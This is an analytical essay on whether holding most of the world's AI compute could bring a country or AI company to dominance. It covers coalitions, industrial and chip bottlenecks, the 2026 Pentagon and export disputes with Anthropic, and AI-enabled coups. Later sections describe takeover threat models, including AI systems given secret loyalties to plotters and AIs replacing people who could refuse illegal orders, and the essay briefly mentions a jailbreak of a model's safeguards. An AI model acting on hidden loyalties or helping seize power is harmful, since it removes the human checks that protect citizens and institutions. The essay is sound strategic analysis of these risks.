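A share of compute, like a share of warheads, can be a misleading measure of power. A developer could control every chip capable of running some new kind of AI and still have too few to dominate its rivals, or no way to turn the chips' output into force. But unlike atomic bombs, AI systems can help remove such shortages by designing factories and weapons.

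### A race between growth and coalitions

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a leader becomes dominant if it passes a self-sustaining level of power before threatened rivals can recognise the danger, unite and act. The post calls this level "escape velocity". In this account, the outcome depends on how much power the leader has, how fast it gains more, how readily the others unite and how strong they would be together.

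According to the post, Napoleon, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all moved quickly at first, but lost once their expansion slowed and their enemies had time to combine. A company that built superintelligent AI might never slow down enough for its rivals to combine. On this view, a dominant company or government would be much less likely if the transition took ten years.

The coalitions against France needed 22 years to defeat it. On the earlier figures, a leader with a quarter of the world's AI compute would match all its rivals combined after 7.4 months if its private advantage grew sixfold a year. This is close to the leader's best case, since it assumes that rivals learn nothing from it. The rivals might also unite much faster than the European monarchies did. A government can order companies on its own territory to cooperate, and it can restrain one of them without a treaty. The argument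 is therefore stronger for a country that outpaces other countries than for a company that outpaces its competitors at home.

The post's main evidence is that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. The post suggests that a company could go from about $10 billion a year to tens of trillions in less than four years. That would be more than a thousandfold increase, and five months of fast growth is thin evidence that such growth could last that long. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of power, because most of it goes to suppliers who could refuse to sell.

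The post describes Meta's price cuts, large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, and the American government's disputes with Anthropic as the beginnings of a coalition. It also cites Anthropic's success in those disputes as a sign that the company may be escaping control. The post doesn't estimate where escape velocity lies, so almost any event can fit the argument, because resistance counts as evidence that rivals are responding and failed resistance as evidence that they are too late. It proposes tracking revenue growth and national shares of compute, but doesn't say what values would settle the matter.

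One reply to the post adds a reason to expect a single winner. Organisations have usually become harder to manage as they grew, which limited their size. Copies of the same AI, or AIs from one developer, can probably coordinate much better than people or AIs from competing companies. A fleet of chips would then be worth more to one developer than if it were divided among several. The original poster accepted this as a good argument.

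Suppose a coalition of rivals loses 40 percent of its combined output to duplicated work, secrecy and disputes, while the leader loses nothing. To match the coalition, a leader with a quarter of the compute then needs to be 1.8 times as efficient as its rivals instead of 3 times. At equal efficiency, it needs 37.5 percent of the compute. The 40 percent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real loss. Rivals could reduce the loss by all running copies of one model, such as a good open-weight one, but they would still have to agree on what the copies should do and trust whoever trained them.

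Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects coalitions to prevail. He thinks that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware limits how fast AI can improve itself, and that the leading developers are too close together for one to get far ahead before the others catch up. He also expects AI systems to form coalitions against any that threatened to dominate. One possible result is what he calls an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few AIs compete without any of them winning. Anthropic and OpenAI are currently close, which fits his view, but this would be weaker evidence if one of them automated its research months before the other.

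### The missing count of failures

The three conquests Kokotajlo describes refute the claim that a conqueror must start with a majority. But he chose them because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often small forces succeed. The same three victories could have come from ten attempts or a thousand.

He anticipated this objection. After reading about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that other Europeans of the time had made similar conquests, and he found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. That is some evidence of a pattern, but anyone who searches for successful conquerors will tend to find them. When someone asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. Stronger states also defeated some Europeans, as when Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522.

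The three cases aren't independent either. Two neighbouring kingdoms carried out all three conquests within about 30 years, with similar weapons and experience, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow. Together they may provide little more evidence than one case. The same caution applies to Napoleon and the Axis, whom people remember because coalitions stopped them. Estimating the odds for an AI leader with a quarter of the world's compute would require a list of every serious attempt at dominance, including each side's initial strength and later allies.

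## Factories, armed forces and the limits of a compute majority

A country with most of the world's AI compute might still depend on what others can supply, as Cortés depended on native allies for nearly all his soldiers. AI can design a missile or plan a blockade, but somebody has to mine the metal, generate the power, build the missiles and crew the ships. Some writers therefore doubt that even 60 or 70 percent of the world's chips would be enough for dominance. The doubt applies directly to the United States, because its companies own most AI compute but China makes more of many things that a long conflict would use up.

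### When more thinking adds little

Suppose a product takes ten weeks to make, with two weeks for design and planning and eight for building it with the machines available. If AI does the cognitive work twice as fast, the product takes nine weeks, so output rises by 11 percent. Even if AI does that work instantly, the product takes eight weeks, and output rises by only 25 percent. Doubling the machines instead would cut the time to six weeks and raise output by 67 percent.

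As a formula, with cognitive work C and physical capital K both starting at 1, this is

output = 1 / (0.2/C + 0.8/K)

The elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and physical capital here is 0.5, low enough for a shortage of either to limit output. If a leader has 60 percent of the world's cognitive work and 20 percent of its physical capital, and its rivals pool the rest, the leader's output is 0.23 and the rivals' is 0.67. Even with unlimited cognitive work, the leader would reach only 0.25. To match its rivals' output with 60 percent of the cognitive work, it would have to get 3.4 times as much from each machine as they do.

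The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are invented, and the right ones depend on the task. A cyberattack needs little physical capital beyond the chips, while an invasion needs a great deal. The formula also assumes that AI only plans how to use a fixed set of machines. If AI can make the machines more productive or build more of them, K changes too, and the argument is then about how fast K changes.

### Where the United States is behind

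Despite its small share of AI compute, China leads on every measure in the table below. The manufacturing figures are World Bank data from TheGlobalEconomy.com's *China* and Trading Economics' *United States*. They measure value added, the value of factories' output minus the cost of the materials and parts they buy. The counts of robots in use come from the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) and Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025). The counts of new robots come from the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The electricity figures come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper.

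| Measure | China | United States | China's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4.66 trillion | $2.91 trillion | 1.6 times |
| Electricity generated, 2023 | 9,500 terawatt-hours | 4,300 terawatt-hours | 2.2 times |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 times |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | about 38,500 | 9.2 times |

China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. China's lead in manufacturing is probably wider in physical output than in dollars, because many goods are cheaper in China. Lyu and Chen (2026), in *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world*, a commentary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put China's share of world manufacturing value added at nearly 30 percent in 2025. They add that China is the only country with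 every type of industry in the United Nations' classification, which would help if trade broke down.

Ships and drones matter most directly for war. A June 2026 Congressional Research Service report, which Legis1 summarises, lists both among the main successes of China's 2015 industrial plan, along with semiconductors, electric vehicles, communications equipment and solar panels. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) found that China had met or exceeded many of the plan's targets across ten key technologies, and usually made large gains where it fell short.

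Other evidence is less favourable to China. The Chinese Academy of Engineering rates countries' manufacturing on its development as well as its size. For 2024 it gave the United States 191 points, and Germany, China and Japan between 120 and 140 each (Li 2025, *China becomes the world's fourth manufacturing power*). Foreign suppliers still sold 45 percent of the industrial robots that China installed in 2025. China's manufacturing value added, measured in dollars, was lower in 2024 than at its 2021 peak. Baldwin (2025), in *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, concludes that China still holds that position but has been losing ground, though his data end in 2022.

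The armed forces are harder to rank. The United States spends more on its military than China and has more aircraft carriers and nuclear warheads, while China has more soldiers and more warships. Existing forces matter most in a short war, but in a long one each side has to replace what it loses, so a larger industrial base matters more.

A country can also lead in AI but be slow to put it to military use. Experts consulted for *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) thought China highly unlikely to produce a major AI breakthrough, but thought it might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its weapons and working practices. The first prediction has held up so far, since the frontier models have all been American, but the second remains open. China's current five-year plan, to 2030, aims to turn AI research towards physical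 uses, with robots as a main source of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

### The chip supply chain

Even a country with a majority of the world's AI compute depends on industry, much of it abroad. American companies such as Nvidia and Google design most AI chips. ASML makes the only lithography machines that can print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of the chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Packaging plants, mostly in Taiwan, then join the memory to the processors. The United States takes part in most of these steps but can't do all of them alone.

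The step with the least capacity limits total output. If designers, ASML and TSMC could deliver 100 chips but the memory makers could supply memory for only 70, the world would get 70 chips. A leader that built its own fabrication plants would still have to wait for memory.

Whoever holds the most chips must also keep buying them to stay ahead. Data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years, but a leader that stopped buying would lose its position much sooner because the world total is growing quickly. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, the total grows by a factor of 2.25 each year. If a leader with 60 percent of the world's AI compute received no more chips while its rivals' fleets grew at that rate, its share would fall to 40 percent after one year and 23 percent after two. Its required efficiency ratio would rise from 0.67 to 3.4 over those two years, before any of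 its chips wore out.

Suppliers are unlikely to cut off the United States on purpose, because they need American chip designs, software and equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. A war over Taiwan is a more likely cause of a shortage, but it would cut off everyone who buys chips there, so shares of compute would change slowly. The main supply left unaffected would be China's own production, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at 1 to 4 percent of American AI chip production in 2025. The United States might therefore keep its compute majority through such a war and still face an opponent with more factories for nearly everything else.

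### Power and the case for a coalition

AI chips need electricity, and the equipment that supplies it is scarce. The United States imports most of its large transformers, which convert electricity between the high voltages of long-distance lines and the lower voltages customers use, and China makes many of their critical parts. The wait for a transformer in North America averages over two years and can reach five. Some data centres avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. But large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

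AI data centres worldwide will probably need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. If the United States hosted three quarters of that, it would have to supply at least 75 gigawatts. By another estimate they cite, the country added only about 50 gigawatts of round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023. Capacity has since grown faster, but local opposition has also increased, and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new data centres.

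Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They recommend a loose coalition of democracies that would share sites, power, capital and supply chains. Including American allies would considerably narrow the electricity gap with China, and including India would put the coalition well ahead. Germany, Japan and South Korea would add manufacturing expertise, and European countries already make more steel, cars and ships than the United States. The coalition would still need to reduce its dependence on China for processing critical minerals.

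Their conclusion is about the whole world's infrastructure, and a country could hold well over half of the chips without building all of it. Their financial model doesn't show how much one country could build, either. It compares what a 100-megawatt data centre would earn in ten countries, not including China. In the model, delay costs more than expensive electricity or lost tax breaks. A typical large project takes 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 in Germany.

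A coalition would also divide control of the majority it created. If the United States had 45 percent of the world's AI compute and its allies another 20, the bloc would hold 65 percent, but could use it all only for purposes its members agreed on. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of world supply would probably let the country hosting it do real harm by threatening to switch it off. An ally with 5 percent could use that threat against the bloc's leader as well as against China.

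### How fast machines could multiply

AI might remove these shortages itself. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three stages of what they call an industrial explosion. In the first, AI directs human workers. Someone with a camera and an earpiece could follow expert instructions in an existing factory, so this stage needs few new machines. In the second, robots and automated factories build more of themselves without human labour. In the third, machines assemble products with atomic precision.

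Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast the second stage could go if AI could do human cognitive work and there were no other new technology. He uses 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. These tables show how much steel, power and machinery the economy needs to make more of the same. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of such a system.

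By this method, a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today the United States has no spare workers to staff extra factories, so it consumes about four fifths of what it produces and grows much more slowly. If robots did the work, nearly all output could go into expansion. In a simplified example, every $100 of machines and buildings produces $70 of new ones each year, after accounting for repairs. If the new ones went to work at once, the stock would double in about a year. In Binder's calculation, an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

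The robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot working 24 hours a day, replacing labor paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder also answers the bottleneck objection. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so growth would barely slow even if minerals became much more expensive. Oil would run short, but an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could still double about every two years.

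The answer about labour works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which might be as specialised as maintaining ASML's machines. The tables also record purchases in dollars, so they can't show whether a part that makes up a tiny share of spending has a substitute. A country cut off from a part with no substitute might have to stop a whole production line.

Yearly doubling is also the pace of an economy already built to reproduce itself. Binder finds that total production would take several years to double starting from today's economy, which has few suitable robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

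Forethought's own estimates go much further. It first put the doubling time at about a year, but Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would impose. At that rate, a stock of machines would grow 8,192-fold in 13 weeks. Nobody has mined, shipped and assembled anything at close to that rate, so weekly doubling presumably requires technology that doesn't yet exist.

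### What robot factories can do now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, are more cautious and start from present factories and suppliers. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. To see how much a sudden rise in demand might speed up production, they looked at wartime industry. American fighter plane output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War pushed the rate to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a major industry, even with huge government spending.

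The first delay is building factories. A robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in the West. Western companies could instead convert car plants in six to ten months. The next problem is a shortage of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

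If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month by mid-2028, less than a year after it begins.

Unlike the other forecast, Denain and Rivière's assumes ordinary human managers and engineers. It also mostly leaves out robots that help to build robots, which they expect to shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production. Superhuman designers might also design a robot that needs fewer precision gears. So their figures are a reasonable guide only to the first two or three years.

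### Weapons and head starts

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give slow robotics as one reason to doubt that AGI would quickly make its owner dominant. They draw on a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who inferred from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI was unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and better AI is of limited help until factories can make those weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer this as one possible view of the short term. They add that a leader may need far better AI than its rivals have to dominate them, because weapons designed by slightly weaker AI might still be good enough for defence.

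Drones are an awkward example for this argument, because manufacturers can increase production of drones faster than production of most other robots. The war in Ukraine led to the production of more than 2 million small attack drones a year, starting in workshops rather than traditional factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030. But a surge in drones need not favour the country with more compute, because China is already strong in drone manufacturing and could use the same designs if it stole or copied them.

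If AI does make industry grow quickly, the value of a head start depends on how many times the leader's industry doubles before rivals get similar AI. Suppose that American industry starts doubling first, that Chinese industry doesn't grow until China has comparable AI, and that both then double at the same pace. If Chinese industry starts *R* times as large, American industry must double log₂ *R* times during its head start to match it. The table applies this formula to China's present advantages.

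| China's present advantage | Head start needed if industry doubles every week | Every year | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 1.6 times | 5 days | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| Electricity, 2.2 times | 8 days | 14 months | 4.6 years |
| Robots in use, 5.1 times | 17 days | 28 months | 9.5 years |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. With industry doubling every year, that lead would multiply American manufacturing by 1.5, slightly less than the United States needs to match China. If output doubled every week, seven months would be far more than enough. If the first doubling took four years, the same lead would make little difference. To reach ten times China's manufacturing output, the United States would need a head start of four doublings, which is four weeks at the fastest of these rates and 16 years at the slowest.

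The calculation assumes that both countries build equally fast, but China currently builds factories in less than half the time. If that continued, an American head start would shrink once China had similar AI. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian country could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to AGI. China might do so if it followed a few months behind in AI and had more factories to convert.

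Despite these delays, a compute majority could still lead to industrial and military dominance. If rivals went without comparable AI for 15 years and didn't attack, even a leader whose industry doubled every three or four years could probably build whatever it needed. But a longer buildup would give rivals more time to copy the AI, form a coalition, strengthen their nuclear forces or sabotage the project. They would also have plenty of warning, because thousands of new factories and the power stations to run them would be hard to hide.

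## Disputes between governments and AI companies over who decides

A government can regulate data centres in its territory, seize them or cut off their power. A company with 60 percent of the world's AI compute could therefore lose the use of it even if its rivals added no chips. But a government can do this only if officials give the orders and other people carry them out. Two disputes in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic show how this authority works in practice, although the company wasn't trying to dominate anyone.

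### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't address the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

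Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. If the military had broken the rules, the company might never have found out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now Secretary of War) objected to the restrictions on principle. He told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it.

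At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the merger in *AI 2027*, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

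Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

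That ban threatened Anthropic's compute as well as its sales. The cloud companies that rent hardware to Anthropic, such as Amazon and Google, also work for the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal designation in early March was much narrower and excluded Anthropic only from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems.

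### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled them illegal. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company.

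The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim, because the company had no access to models the military was already running. Two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin doubted that Michael would have written this to a company he believed to be a saboteur.

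The appeals court in Washington, which reviewed the designation under the other law, was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war.

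On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the law. At a hearing in May, those two judges had worried that the model was an unpredictable "black box". The dissenter, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

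On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but under Lin's ruling it may not forbid those contractors to deal with Anthropic on anything else.

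The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the plan for classified work. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC, adds that the removal took about two months longer than planned. Claude was built into several systems, including the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. The Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI while it removed Claude.

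### The June export order

The second dispute was shorter and affected far more people. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) cites a report by Reuters, which obtained the letter, that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

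According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. That evening, the company announced that it was shutting off both models for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so the company thought applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent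 process set out in law.

Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list included major American companies and government agencies, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the Commerce Department ended the restrictions on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

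Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented because it controlled the use of a model, not just the transfer of technology. It is unclear whether the law allows that, but the order took effect long before a court could have fully considered the question.

### What each side could do to the other

These events can be read as showing that the state is far stronger than AI companies. A government department sent a single letter, and a model used by hundreds of millions of people came off the market the same day. Having 60 percent of the world's AI compute would have made little difference to the company, so long as its managers obeyed the law. Spreading its data centres across several countries wouldn't have helped much either, because the order applied to an American company's technology wherever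 its users were.

The Pentagon's measures worked more slowly, but Anthropic told the court that they might reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the most it could earn from its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. The company would probably have survived because its revenue was growing so fast, but a smaller one might not have.

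The other reading is that the government needed Anthropic too much to punish it for long. Hegseth banned the company and in the same post required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. In April, while Lin's injunction was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. When Lutnick relaxed the June order, government agencies were among the first to regain access. The cryptographic findings later showed that Anthropic also had information the government wanted.

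A government that cripples its leading AI companies also weakens its country's position. If the leading American developers had to stop all research for three months while Chinese developers continued, they would lose nearly all of their 93-day lead over the best open-weight model.

However, Anthropic's leverage didn't get it the contract it wanted. The Pentagon had other suppliers with models almost as good, and it gave up Claude rather than accept two restrictions. It's also unclear why Lutnick ended the June order. He may have needed the models back in use, or Anthropic may have convinced him that its safeguards were adequate.

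A company with most of the world's compute and a two-year lead would be much harder to replace, and its government would have a much stronger reason to take control of it. Hegseth's two threats suit different cases, since a government can blacklist a supplier it is able to replace but may try to compel one it can't. He never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the law could make unwilling engineers keep improving a model. The disputes of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about a company that no one could replace.

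Much of Anthropic's protection came from the courts, which are part of the state. The government complied with Judge Lin's injunction for more than five months, although it disagreed with her. The LessWrong post on escape velocity suggests that the company may be escaping control. Anthropic's defeat in September weakens that suggestion. Even without the defeat, Anthropic would not have escaped the state, because it relied on officials to obey judges.

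The Pentagon also had a reasonable concern about the power of its suppliers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Government lawyers feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery. Lin found no basis for this fear, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concern therefore applies to every supplier, and it would become more serious if armed forces relied on AI for more of their work.

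### Replacing the people who can refuse

The government's orders, and the court orders against them, all depended on people to carry them out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove that dependence. A small group or even one person might seize power, including in an established democracy, by using AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

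*AI-enabled coups* notes that even a dictator today needs soldiers and civil servants. A head of state could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could also give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they seemed to serve the public until the plotters needed them. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, which is easier if one project is far ahead of the others and few people run it.

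AI could make a coup much easier even if it replaced only some of the people involved. Suppose a plot fails if any participant refuses and exposes it, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, independently of the rest. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6 percent chance of avoiding exposure, while one that needs 10 has a 60 percent chance. In reality, refusal and obedience both tend to spread because people watch what others do, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who might be the first to refuse.

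People's refusal to carry out illegal orders may also be a weaker check than it looks. After Trump's post on 27 February, eight agencies outside the Pentagon issued orders to stop using Claude, most of them within hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found those orders illegal. But giving up a software product is a minor matter, and the same officials might well refuse to help cancel an election.

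Of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, autonomous weapons could do the work of soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and mass surveillance could do the work of informers. A supplier's refusal could therefore become a new check on rulers as AI weakens the old ones. That check would fail if another supplier with comparable AI agreed to allow these uses, and the Pentagon already had several suppliers to choose from.

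### Taking over a state with little compute

A group inside a government doesn't have to outproduce the rest of the world to take over its own country. The required efficiency ratio doesn't apply here, because the judges, officers and protesters who might stop a coup may have no advanced AI. On Dean's forecast, about 1 percent of the world's AI compute would be enough to run a million superintelligent AIs by late 2027. That would be plenty to plan a coup, monitor opponents and run government offices, even if other countries held the rest of the compute.

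Exclusive access to advanced AI would matter more than the number of chips. If courts, the legislature and opposition parties had similar AI, they could use it to uncover the plot or organise resistance. A head of state with 2 percent of the world's compute and the only advanced AI in the country might therefore be more dangerous at home than one with 60 percent whose opponents also had advanced AI.

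Soldiers are harder to replace with AI than officials, because replacing them requires building physical machines. Humanoid robots are still rare, and drones can't do everything that troops do. People plotting to seize power early on would probably still need part of the army, and its officers could refuse.

If the coup succeeded, the group behind it would control the US government and could order the five American companies with the most chips to cooperate. That might give the group a majority of the world's compute, but it would not have needed one to take power.

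### Consent at home and abroad

A group that seized power would also have to keep it, which is easier when people regard a government as legitimate. Anthropic shut off two models because of a letter it thought was wrong, and no police were needed to make it do so. A government that had openly broken the constitution could expect less cooperation, so it would have to watch and force people who would otherwise have complied.

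Plotters could try to keep this cooperation by making the takeover look legal. They might declare a national emergency and ask judges to defer to them on security. The Washington court's decisions show that judges may defer a great deal in wartime, although those cases concerned which software the Pentagon could buy, not whether a president could stay in office.

AI could also make public consent less important. A ruler who needs people's labour has reason to fear a general strike, but would have much less to fear if AI and robots did most of the work. People could still block roads and damage power lines, but a ruler with good surveillance and many armed drones might stop them.

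Foreign governments and companies would be harder to control. A group that took over the United States might direct the 71 percent of the world's AI compute that the five companies own. But if foreign suppliers stopped sending the group new chips, that share would fall to about a third in two years at the growth rate forecast for *AI 2027*. Host governments could also shut down or seize data centres abroad.

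Other countries might not cut the group off. They rely on American chip designs and military protection, and governments often trade with regimes that came to power by force. But a new regime would need time to build its own chip factories, and hostile states would keep their nuclear weapons. Foreign acceptance therefore matters much less for seizing a country than for dominating the world from it.
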